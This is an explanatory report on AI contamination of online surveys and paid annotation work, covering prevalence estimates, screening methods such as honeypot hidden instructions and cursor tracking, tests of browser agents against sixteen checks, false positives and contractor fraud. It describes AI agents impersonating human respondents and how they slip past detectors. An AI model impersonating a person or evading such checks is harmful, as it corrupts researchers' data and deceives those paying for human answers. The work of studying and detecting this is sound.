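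By these rules, 8% of the Prolific group had used a chatbot, compared with 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk group. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 19%, but sampling error cannot explain so large a gap. Two in five Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, while no Prolific participants did. Some of those accounts may have belonged to a single operation, like the room full of computers that Moss saw. Xu and Malkin found no sign that any participant had used a browser agent.

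They also tried to stop the chatbot use. On Prolific they asked one group to promise not to use AI, and suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with groups of 50 that difference could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a chatbot, a large drop even allowing for the different signs they had to use to judge this group. Data quality did not improve, and 29.4% of this group gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about handling personal data. Another 13.7% of responses arrived with no keystroke record, which suggests that those participants had interfered with the page.

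Less AI may not mean better data, because suspected chatbot users were weaker participants in general. Only 67.4% of them answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, although the leading chatbots all get that question right. They seem to have used a chatbot for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest, so blocking the chatbot left the same careless people in the sample.

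The highest figure for Prolific comes from a group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) wrote of repeatedly seeing "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". According to a box in the paper, the number came from a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a single page with an open question. Some of the answers were plainly a chatbot's, but people also copy text for other reasons, such as looking up a word. In Xu and Malkin's data, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at least once, but only 23% met the stricter test for chatbot use.

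Rilla's group presented the episode as an illustration, not an empirical finding. For the main study they added bot checks, blocked copying and pasting, and hid an instruction in white text that only software would read. In that study, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% included "hazelnut", the word planted in the hidden text. A few others passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers. The 45% is best treated as an upper limit for pasted answers on one unprotected page.

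### Admitting it and doing it

Participants' own reports of AI use give middling numbers. Westwood cites a finding that 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes what appears to be the same survey, which asked around 800 participants whether they had ever used a chatbot for such questions. About a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than one in ten said they did so very often. The 34.3% counts people who have ever used AI this way, so the share of answers affected may be far smaller. A narrower question produced a smaller figure in the survey behind *Hybrid Panels* (2026), where 6% of Prolific participants said they used AI to write answers or pick options, 73% said they did not use it at all, and the rest said they used it for minor changes of wording.

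*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., October 2026) provides the best evidence on AI-assisted answers, drawn from ChatGPT histories rather than confessions or guesses from typing patterns. It studied 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and volunteered to share their histories. It matched those histories against each worker's record of completed studies and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had materially contributed to an answer. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

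ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%. The researchers found no upward trend over more than three years, which is surprising given how much better and more popular chatbots became. Yet 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, so asking workers whether they have ever used it can make the problem look much larger than counting assisted submissions does. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, or more than 200 each. Without them the rate falls to 0.4%.

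Sehgal's team also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. When asked directly, 11% admitted having used AI to help with a study. Others received lists of statements and reported only how many were true. Some lists included a statement about using AI, and the difference in average counts gave an estimate of 14% without anyone having to admit it individually. About 63% of the workers surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If they behave like the 408 volunteers, at least 43% of the pool has used it on a study at some point, about three times the 14% estimate. The true figure may be lower, because the volunteers had completed about 1,750 submissions each on average and so had more chances than most to use it. Even so, self-reports probably miss a good deal of AI use.

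In 55% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for a question about attitudes, preferences or evaluations, where an answer's value comes from the person who gives it. Researchers accepted 99.6% of assisted submissions, practically the same rate as for unassisted ones. They approved all 60 assisted submissions in studies that the team could confirm had banned AI. The acceptance rate for AI-assisted answers on Prolific is therefore close to 1 in the break-even formula.

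At 1%, this kind of contamination is far below the level at which the market for answers failed in the worked example, where buyers could not tell good answers from bad. But the study covers only one well-regarded platform and one chatbot, and 76.5% of the volunteers also used another AI service more than once a month, so the true rate could be higher. Sampling weekly ChatGPT users, on the other hand, pushes the estimate up. Of the 767 people the team could have matched, 425 agreed to share their Prolific records, and someone running many fake accounts would be unlikely to agree. An autonomous agent running on other software would not appear in a ChatGPT history. The records also end in February 2026, just as cheap ready-made agents were arriving.

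### The dispute in print

The public dispute about prevalence began on 24 February 2026, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, printed a letter by Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* They extended Westwood's warning to behavioural experiments, in which participants respond to a long series of trials on screen. They also suggested that bots might already be in one of their own Prolific datasets, based on the pattern of response times, including how similar each one was to the one before.

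Chetverikov, in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data, compared them with results from a similar task that people had done offline, and found no grounds for the suspicion. Van der Stigchel's group accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, agreeing that response times could not establish that bots were present. They maintained their warning, but now based it on what agents can do rather than on what was in their data. They supplied videos in which bots, created using only prompts, carried out three typical experiments.

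Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied to the original letter under a title that called AI contamination "real and substantial". Their reply dealt with AI-assisted answers, and according to Sehgal and colleagues, they projected that assistance at a rate of 4.4% would inflate an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. That rate is more than four times what Sehgal's team later observed. In a different simulation, 10% assistance shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, so AI help can push a result either way.

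Rothschild and colleagues sent the journal their own letter on 27 February, which it rejected in May. Gordon, a co-author of the Prolific-funded study, also signed it. They separated the three ways AI can get into an answer, and complained that Westwood and Frederick gave no sign of having used established methods to discourage chatbot use before measuring it, so the rate was probably higher than a typical researcher would see. They also objected that the reply gave no questionnaire, sampling plan or analysis code, so readers cannot tell what the 4.4% measured.

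Westwood released the code that generates the answers, so the letter is less fair to the original paper when it says that Westwood withheld the code and that nobody can therefore validate the central claims. The letter's stronger point is that no one in this exchange had shown an agent keeping an account active in a managed panel, study after study, without the platform noticing. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* grants that Westwood proved agents can pass as human in a survey, but notes that the paper did not show them entering the panels in large numbers.

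Rothschild's group called for researchers to test agents inside real survey platforms, but such a test would be hard to run independently. A researcher who did it secretly would break the platform's rules and put fake answers into other people's studies, and one who asked permission would need help from a company with a financial interest in the result. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* documents irregularities in data from Prolific and argues that researchers who buy survey data rely on even reputable platforms for checks they cannot make themselves.

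Any estimate may also soon be out of date. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. Rilla and colleagues argued in September 2026 that today's low counts are a poor guide to future risk because anyone can run cheap agents at home. No field study has yet found the increase they forecast.

### What each figure counts

| Source | Figure | Setting | What it counts |
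|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood | 99.8% | No panel | Attention checks that one agent passed |
| Gordon's team | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere | 10 platforms | Respondents with signs of automation |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6–41% | Seven platforms | Participants who failed AI tests, including some humans |
| Xu and Malkin | 8% and 83.7% | Prolific and Mechanical Turk, 2025 | Participants with signs of chatbot help |
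| Rilla and colleagues (2025) | 45% | One page of a Prolific pilot | Participants who copied or pasted anything |
| Stanford Graduate School of Business | About a third | Prolific | People who say they have ever used a chatbot on written answers |
| *Hybrid Panels* | 6% | Prolific | People who say they use AI to write or choose answers |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 11–14% | Prolific, July 2026 | Workers who report ever using AI on a study |
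| Sehgal and colleagues | 68% | 408 weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific | Workers who had ever used ChatGPT on a study |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 1% | The same 408 workers | Submissions with material help from ChatGPT |

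## Can screening tell AI answers from human ones?

Every estimate of how common AI answers are in survey panels depends on a method of telling them from human ones. Platforms and researchers use the same methods to decide which answers to discard and which participants to pay. A method can miss an AI answer or wrongly flag a real person as AI (a *false positive*).

### What each kind of check measures

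Attention checks catch careless people, but language models read everything, so Westwood's agent passed nearly all the checks. *Trap questions* ask whether respondents have done something almost nobody has, such as visiting the International Space Station. They catch people who say yes to everything in the hope of qualifying, which agents rarely do.

Some newer screening questions use images that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. In *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research*, six such questions caught 97.1% of 526 agents, while traditional attention checks caught 2.3%. The six questions also flagged 4.1% of 1,007 human participants.

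Bot-detection services examine the visitor's browser and connection, not the answers. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visit from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably human), based partly on how the visitor behaves. Cloudflare checks the reputation of the IP address and the technical details of the browser. Neither is likely to catch AI-assisted answers.

Researchers can also plant *honeypots*, which are instructions or tick-boxes that people cannot see but software may find in the page's code. An answer that obeys a hidden instruction is strong evidence of AI, although screen readers used by blind people may also pick up some hidden text.

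Typing and paste records show how a participant entered an answer. A 70-word answer with no keystrokes came from somewhere else, possibly the participant's own notes. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to log only patterns, such as typing versus pasting, and never sensitive information. In *open-text analysis*, software or human readers examine the wording of written answers.

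Each screening method covers only part of a survey. Prolific offers researchers a detector for AI-assisted answers, but it works only on open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of AI-assisted submissions included help with choices, ratings or exact answers, which the detector does not check.

### Nine agents against sixteen checks

Rilla and colleagues put their nine agent set-ups through a survey with sixteen pass-or-fail checks, running each set-up forty times. They compared the agents' answers with those of 3,242 people who had taken the survey on Prolific in October and November 2025. The main checks gave these results:

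| Check | Runs in which it caught the agent |
|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | All runs of Browser Use and Manus, 60% for GPT Agent, at most 30% for the others |
| Cloudflare | None |
| Invisible tick-box | From 3% (GPT Agent) to 100% (Browser Use) |
| Paste record | All runs of Perplexity Comet and GPT Agent, none for the others |
| Hidden instruction to insert planted words (most effective of three versions) | All runs of the five set-ups that used an open-source browser extension, none for the four commercial agents |
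| Hidden request for the agent's own instructions | None |
| Picture that resembles a famous optical illusion but is not one | 0% to 43% |
| Question about AI use | 40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at most 8% for the others |

Each of the nine set-ups failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Cloudflare, the anti-bot service that had stopped Skyvern, caught none of them.

The checks work much better in combination. Together, reCAPTCHA, the paste record and the best hidden instruction would have caught all 360 runs. But Rilla's team had not tuned the agents to get past the checks, and two of the commercial agents pasted text despite instructions to type. A developer could correct behavior like this.

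The team also measured how far the agents' answers were from those of the human participants. Written answers separated the two groups best, by a wide margin for every set-up. The cheapest agents, which use models that run on a home computer, wrote the least human-like text, with a median distance of 21, compared with 16 for the commercial agents. They were closer to people than the commercial agents were on timing and other behaviour, so they are easier to catch by what they write than by timing.

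The distance for text adds up differences across the 1,024 numbers that represent each answer, while a measure like completion time is a single number, so text would score higher even if the agents were equally unusual on both. Forty real people chosen at random would score about 5 on text by chance alone. The agents' scores of 16 to 21 are still well above that, but they compare the average of forty runs with the average of thousands of people, whereas a buyer usually has to judge one respondent.

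### Judging one respondent

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested that harder task in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*. They used three surveys from before 2020, so that every original answer was certain to be human. The surveys covered PhD students, academics who use social media, and mental health among technology workers. Language models then produced AI versions by polishing a person's own answer, by answering from the question alone, or, as agents, by completing the whole survey while imitating a particular respondent.

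Wang's team ran six existing text detectors on the results and scored each by the chance that it ranks a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The best detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.93 on answers that a model had written from the question alone. The scores were mostly between 0.55 and 0.74 on polished answers, and between 0.50 and 0.65 on answers from the imitating agents.

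The weak result on answers polished with AI may matter least, because the opinions are still the participant's own. The result on agents that imitate people is more serious, because an operator who wants to be paid has a strong incentive to use one. Detection is hard partly because people write so little in surveys. The typical respondent to the social-media survey wrote nine words in total.

Wang's team did better by looking at a respondent's answers together. In the mental-health survey, for example, agents typically answered ten written questions where people answered two. The method combines four signals of this kind and needs only five responses known to be human for comparison. It raised the average score on imitating agents from 0.61 to 0.75. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of people, it caught 27.7% of the agents, while the best existing detectors caught 12.0%. The method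 needs a survey with several written questions, and its average score was only 0.66 in the hardest of the four agent settings.

General-purpose text detectors also perform poorly on human writing. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites an audit of four detectors on 1,992 everyday texts, in which the freely available ones misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI-generated. When the auditors allowed at most 0.5% false positives, only one commercial detector could still find AI text.

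People vary in how well they can tell AI text from human text. According to the same source, five people who used language models daily made one mistake in 300 articles, but participants in a Japanese web survey recognised human text only 31.5% of the time. Xu and Malkin had two researchers rate the written answers in their drone survey. Other evidence, itself uncertain, suggested that 46 participants had used chatbots. The raters missed 11 of them and suspected six other participants.

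Some of the AI-assisted answers in the drone survey were easy to spot. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Six of the 16 chose Alan Turing. The other participants were more likely to name a relative, a friend or a performer.

Other records were less useful. Frequent switching between browser tabs predicted suspected chatbot use with 79.9% accuracy, but calling everyone human would have been right 76.9% of the time. Suspected users typically took ten minutes to finish the survey, compared with six for the rest, although with so few people the difference could be chance. Removing respondents who finish too fast is therefore unlikely to catch them.

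### Screening a real poll

Laboratory tests use answers whose origin the researchers know, but Mercer (2026) tested screening on an actual opt-in sample for the Pew Research Center in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*. Pew surveyed 11,114 US adults between 14 and 19 November 2024 and compared three ways of removing bogus respondents.

One of Pew's checks was a set of four trap questions, about a made-up social network, payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920, a visit to the International Space Station, and service on a rare type of icebreaker. Between 6% and 10% of respondents said yes to each. Another check was Sentry, a half-minute test that CloudResearch places before a survey. It includes a written question and looks for a tendency to answer yes, inattention and technical signs of fraud. Pew let people who failed Sentry continue so it could see the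 effect of removing them.

The third method, voter-file matching, is to ask respondents for their name and address and look for them in a commercial database of registered voters. Campaign pollsters use it on the theory that someone who gives a verifiable identity is probably honest. Only 49% of Pew's respondents agreed to give their details, and Pew found a match for 73% of those.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter-file matching |
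|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Answered yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave irrelevant, nonsensical or AI-like written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average effect of listing an option first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Trap questions and Sentry both improved the data. The last quality measure, the effect of option order, is probably the fairest comparison. Trap questions screen out yes-sayers and Sentry screens out people who write bad answers, so each method was bound to do well on its own measure. The order of the options should not matter to an attentive person. Trap questions cut its effect by four points and Sentry by three, although Sentry removed more than two and a half times as many people. Many of the extra people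 Sentry removed may therefore have been no worse than those who stayed.

Voter-file matching made the data worse by removing the wrong people. Only 3% of respondents who declined to give their details said yes to nearly everything, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give them. Many honest people withheld their details for privacy, while some bogus respondents supplied details, perhaps someone else's, that matched a real voter.

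All three methods also moved the presidential result further from the truth. The unscreened poll had Kamala Harris and Donald Trump tied at 48%, about two points too low for Trump. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for Trump, probably because he had won. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, similar respondents had favoured Joe Biden, who won that year. Genuine respondents in the newer poll leaned too far toward Harris, and the bogus Trump votes had offset some of that error. Removing bad answers does not correct an unrepresentative sample, and it can make a poll look less accurate.

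Pew did this fieldwork before browser agents were widely available, and only about 1% of the written answers looked AI-generated, so the results mostly show how screening performs against human fraud. CloudResearch supplied both the Sentry system and the sample, which came from the Lucid marketplace.

### A contest between agents and detectors

CloudResearch argues for detecting AI agents by their cursor movements rather than their answers. According to its report *The Bot Olympics*, people overshoot with the cursor and then correct, while current agents jump straight to the target. The company claims that its system caught every commercially available agent and flagged no humans. In an April 2026 presentation, *The “Existential Threat” of AI Agents to Survey Research*, Litman (2026) reported that blind tests caught more than 99% of agents and flagged under 1% of people.

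These are a vendor's claims about its own product. Rilla's team did not record cursor movements, so its results neither support nor contradict the claims. Even if the claims are true, cursor movements can reveal only software that operates the page, not a person who gets answers from a chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users clicked the mouse almost exactly as often as everyone else.

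As a public test, CloudResearch offered $50,000 to anyone whose agent could get past the detectors. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is to judge the contest. For each agent entered, the team mixes 500 runs with 500 verified people, hides which is which from both sides, and scores the detectors on how many agents they catch and how many people they wrongly flag. In the spring, CloudResearch expected results within weeks. In July, *The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026) still listed the first round as under way, and the organisers had published no scores.

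An independent blind test would be a real improvement on vendors' figures, and the plan to repeat it every few months makes sense because agents change quickly. An unclaimed prize would be some evidence that undetectable agents do not yet exist, but not the strong evidence CloudResearch says it would be, because a fraud operator with a working agent might earn more by keeping it secret. On the earlier figures, a $30 account that lasts 100 tasks makes $100, so the prize equals the profit from 500 accounts.

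The false-positive score may also not apply to hurried respondents on a cheap marketplace, because the verified people come from CloudResearch's own panel and may be easier to recognise as human.

### How many flagged answers are human?

Half the responses in the contest come from agents, a far higher share than on a good panel. Because of such differences, a detector that is right about most of the answers it flags on one platform can be wrong about most of those it flags on another.

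Suppose a buyer receives 1,000 answers and uses a detector that catches 95% of AI answers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of the answers come from AI, the detector flags on average 9.5 of the 10 AI answers and 49.5 of the 990 human ones, so 84% of the flagged answers are human. If 30% come from AI, it flags 285 of the 300 AI answers and 35 of the 700 human ones, so only 11% of the flagged answers are human.

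| AI answers in 1,000 | AI answers caught | People flagged | Share of flagged answers that are human | Contamination rate after removing flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 285 | 35 | 11% | 2.2% |

In general, if *f* is the contamination rate, *d* the share of AI answers that the detector catches and *p* the share of people it wrongly flags, then the human share of flagged answers is

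p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + df)

Sehgal's team found that 1% of submissions on Prolific were AI-assisted. At that rate, most of this detector's flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 1% of the people who hadn't used AI.

Weaker detectors give much worse results. The method from Wang's team caught 27.7% of imitating agents at the same 5% error rate. At 1% contamination, 95% of the answers it flags would be human. At 30% contamination, 30% of the flagged answers would be human, but the method would miss so many agents that a quarter of the unflagged answers would still come from AI.

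Combining checks, as Rilla's group recommends, can raise the number of false positives. If each of sixteen independent checks wrongly flags 1% of honest participants, a platform that removes anyone who fails any of them will remove 15% of its honest participants. Requiring two failures cuts that to about 1%, but it would have missed most of the Perplexity Comet runs, which reliably failed only the paste check.

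### Who bears the errors

Refusing to pay for a flagged answer takes money from the worker, whereas discarding it only loses the buyer a little data. In the first row of the table, at $1.50 an answer, refusing to pay for flagged answers withholds $14.25 from fakes and $74.25 from genuine participants. Wang and colleagues recommend using their scores to choose answers for human review, not as grounds for exclusion or non-payment.

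Closing an account at the first detection makes faking unprofitable, but it also shuts out genuine panelists. With a 5% chance of a false flag on each survey, a genuine panelist who takes 100 surveys has less than a 1% chance of keeping the account. At a 1% error rate, the chance is 37%. These figures assume that false flags are independent. In practice, the flags would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, so fewer members would lose their accounts, but some would find it almost impossible to keep one.

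Some detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often than native speakers. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study of seven detectors, one of which labelled nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-written. The detectors rarely misjudged native speakers. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a newer comparison of sixteen systems that also found more false flags for learners of English. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between the two groups only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Almost every survey answer is shorter than that. The same paper notes anecdotal reports that detectors and human readers also mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

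Bias against non-native speakers depends on what the detector measures. The method from Wang's team ignores fluency and vocabulary, and on the largest of the three surveys it flagged non-native speakers less often than native speakers. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single cut-off gave very different false-positive rates for different kinds of text, and recommends against basing any decision about an individual solely on a short-text detector.

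Screening may also remove less-educated respondents. In Pew's test, Sentry flagged people with a high-school education or less 13 percentage points more often than college graduates. Trap questions flagged college graduates most, so the pattern by education is inconsistent. Both methods flagged Hispanic respondents more often than white respondents, by 22 points for trap questions and 19 for Sentry. Mercer attributes the high rates among Hispanic and young respondents mainly to impostors who claim to belong to groups that researchers want, rather than to poor answers from real members.

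That explanation is plausible for education too, but Pew could not tell which of the people it flagged were genuine. A platform could test the explanation by running its checks on people it has met, as Chen, Urminsky and colleagues did for *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, and counting the failures in each group.

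## What is happening to paid annotation work?

AI affects paid annotation through substitution and impersonation. In substitution, the buyer knowingly uses a model instead of a person, which takes work away from annotators. In impersonation, the buyer pays for a person but receives a model's output, which leaves the jobs in place but spoils the data. Substitution tends to remove the jobs that buyers can check most easily, so people are left with the jobs where a chatbot's work is hardest to spot.

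### What annotators sell

Annotators label items, rank model replies and write examples for models to learn from, such as a worked answer to a tax question. Experts such as lawyers and doctors are also paid to explain what is wrong with a model's answer.

Labels are easier to check than rankings or critiques. Nobody can look up the right ranking of two polite emails, and checking a cardiologist's critique takes another cardiologist. Pay tends to rise with the difficulty of checking, reaching $100 an hour or more for some critiques, so people can often earn the most by faking the work that is hardest to check.

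### Chatbots in crowd work

A chatbot can summarise a page of text for well under a cent, so a buyer who offers people $1 per summary presumably wants a person to write it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made that offer on Mechanical Turk around 1 June 2023 for summaries of medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They took the task from an older experiment on how information gets lost when people retell it, where a chatbot's summary would be useless.

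The researchers trained a detector on summaries from the older experiment and new ones from ChatGPT, then ran it on the 46 summaries they received from 44 workers. It classified 46% as AI-written, or 33% when they set it to flag only near-certain cases. Keystroke records supported the result, because the detector flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. With so few summaries, the true figure could lie between about 20% and 61%. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) still presents the 46% as a share of all the platform's workers, but the figure comes from one task, which the researchers chose because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

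A larger team, including Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro, repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023. They estimated in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) that 33% to 35% of 161 workers had used a chatbot. Two of the six authors worked for Prolific, but a figure this high is unfavorable to the company.

The team then split 720 more workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging chatbot use. Some groups received a mild request to summarise in their own words, and others a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI models. Some groups also saw the abstract as an image, which they could not copy as text, or could not copy and paste at all. The 2023 preprint, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gives the estimated share of AI-written summaries in each group:

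| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct instruction with either obstacle cut chatbot use by a little over 40%. Across all the groups, both obstacles and the direct instruction had statistically significant effects, but the mild request did not. Some of the remaining 16% may be false alarms, because in the first Prolific study the detector flagged 9% of the summaries whose writers had pasted nothing. However, those writers could have retyped a chatbot's text.

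The instruction not to use AI seems to have affected what workers admitted more than what they did. When workers faced no obstacle to using a chatbot, it lowered estimated use only from 27.6% to 24.0%, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of about 80. The share who admitted using a chatbot fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. The instruction came with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring, so workers had a good reason not to admit it. A buyer who tells annotators not to use AI and then asks whether they did may therefore be told that they didn't, even if the data is much the same.

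The AI-written summaries were better by one common measure, keeping 40% of the keywords that carried the abstract's essential information, compared with 31% for human summaries. They were also more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of uniformity, compared with 27% for human summaries. The direct instruction slightly lowered the number of keywords that workers kept. A buyer who only wants good summaries has merely overpaid for the AI-written ones, but they ruin the data for a researcher studying how people summarise.

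These rates are much higher than the 1% of Prolific submissions that Sehgal's team found ChatGPT had materially helped with, mostly because the two teams studied different work. Sehgal's team counted every kind of study, including many quick questionnaires, whereas Veselovsky's team tested summarising, which chatbots do well. Annotation jobs that involve writing are more like summarising, so the 1% figure is probably too low for them. Today's rate is hard to estimate because the summarising experiments are more than three years old.

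### What researchers have noticed

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of chatbot use in their data. This figure counts researchers, so it cannot be compared with the estimates for workers. Researchers worried about the problem were also more likely to take part. Among researchers with more than five years of experience, the share was 60%, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for.

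The signs they relied on were weak. Of the 44, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Veselovsky's team found that workers who admitted using a chatbot took 22% less time, but in Xu and Malkin's drone survey, suspected users tended to be slower than everyone else. Only five of the 44 used detection software. Nine knew about the AI use because workers told them.

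Most of the 44 had expected chatbot use, and 31 had taken precautions, usually a warning or attention checks. Twenty-five excluded the suspect answers, 12 kept them with a label, and six kept them without special treatment. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions and seven withheld payment, on evidence that would often not stand up to an appeal.

Researchers also disagree about whether crowd workers should be allowed to use chatbots. Of the 120 survey respondents who gave an opinion, 14 said that workers should never use one, while 61 would accept it in some circumstances, most often for polishing grammar. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in the survey itself, which its instructions did not forbid.

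### Contractors who train the models

AI developers buy most of their rankings and critiques through specialist labour firms, and some of the firms' contractors hand in chatbot output. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that colleagues had been fired for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

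Two of the three worked for Mercor, a firm that supplies professionals to AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. These accounts show that the practice exists and that firms punish it, but not how common it is, because Cox knows only about contractors whom reviewers caught.

An internal document told the reviewers not to use detection software, which it called unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. It also barred them from using AI, even Grammarly or translation software, and from telling contractors why they were under suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide. The secrecy makes sense to protect the method, but it leaves a wrongly accused contractor with little to argue against.

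An earlier case involves Bulba Experts, a programme run by Outlier's owner, Scale AI, that was meant to provide specialists to help train Google's AI systems. According to internal documents that *Inc.* obtained and Futurism described, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. This included gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", and many of the spammers still got paid. Scale AI disputed the story, telling *Inc.* in a statement quoted by ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

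Both accounts could be true, if Scale AI paid for bad work and then filtered it out. Fluent chatbot reasoning is harder to filter than gibberish, though. casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* argues that the trouble began with hiring, because the company recruited in bulk for its "expert" programmes without proper vetting. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes company spreadsheets that outsiders could open. They marked some contractors as cheating and noted that others had lost access by mistake.

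The way a firm pays also affects who is tempted to use AI. On Prolific, where the fee was fixed, finishing in 22% less time raised earnings from £10 an hour to about £12.80. A contractor paid by the hour gains from finishing early only by overstating the hours worked. That gives firms a reason to monitor contractors' screens, which creates privacy and legal risks. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists at least seven class actions against Mercor after a breach that exposed contractors' biometric data and computer screenshots. The plaintiffs allege that the company collected, monitored and shared their data improperly.

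Some bad answers come from people who aren't using AI, so identity checks and AI detectors would miss them. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about picking replies at random or deliberately choosing the worst one, partly to sabotage the models.

### Buyers who use a model openly

Substitution started with simple text labels. By 2023 Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had reported, in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, that ChatGPT did better than the people researchers usually hired. Models have since improved a great deal, and they cost little to use. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* cites a 2026 project that spent $104 on model fees and concluded that even modestly funded studies could afford large-scale annotation. It also objects to treating such fees as the full cost, which would include energy and other resources.

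Outperforming crowd workers can be easy, however. The same study disregarded 23 of its 41 crowd workers for inattentive or otherwise poor work. Local annotators got 80.8% of the examples right, more than crowd workers who described themselves as English-language experts, but they cost more per correct answer. A model that outperforms an unfiltered crowd may therefore still do worse than a small, carefully chosen group of people.

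Velutharambath's team gives a small example of a language model working well as an extra reader. Two of the researchers read 127 written opinions and listed 26 themes, while the model separately made its own list. The model's list largely overlapped with theirs and added two themes they had missed, but people had to merge its many near-duplicates. A person then assigned the themes to the responses. The team did not test whether the model could have done the whole job.

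Models do worse when the buyer wants to know what a range of people think. Veselovsky's team cites evidence that models' answers to multiple-choice questions resemble the opinions of liberal, wealthy people and lean pro-environment. The answers are also too uniform, so even when the average is right, a buyer would underestimate how much people disagree. Some of the researchers in Velutharambath's survey were also concerned about languages with little written text, where models have less to learn from and buyers have fewer ways to check them.

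Buyers usually decide whether a model can replace people by measuring how often its labels match human ones. Impersonation inflates this measure. Suppose a model agrees with genuine annotators 70% of the time, and a third of the "human" labels come from that same model. Measured agreement is then 80%, because the model always agrees with itself. The buyer therefore overestimates how well the model can replace people, which makes substitution more likely.

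### Pay and the end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026. It had stopped accepting new customers two months earlier (The Decoder, 2026, *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*). Buyers had 30 days to approve or reject the last completed jobs, and any work they ignored would be approved automatically (Amazon, 2026, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*). This was the platform's standard rule, and it helps to explain why careless work paid there, since buyers ended up paying for answers they never checked.

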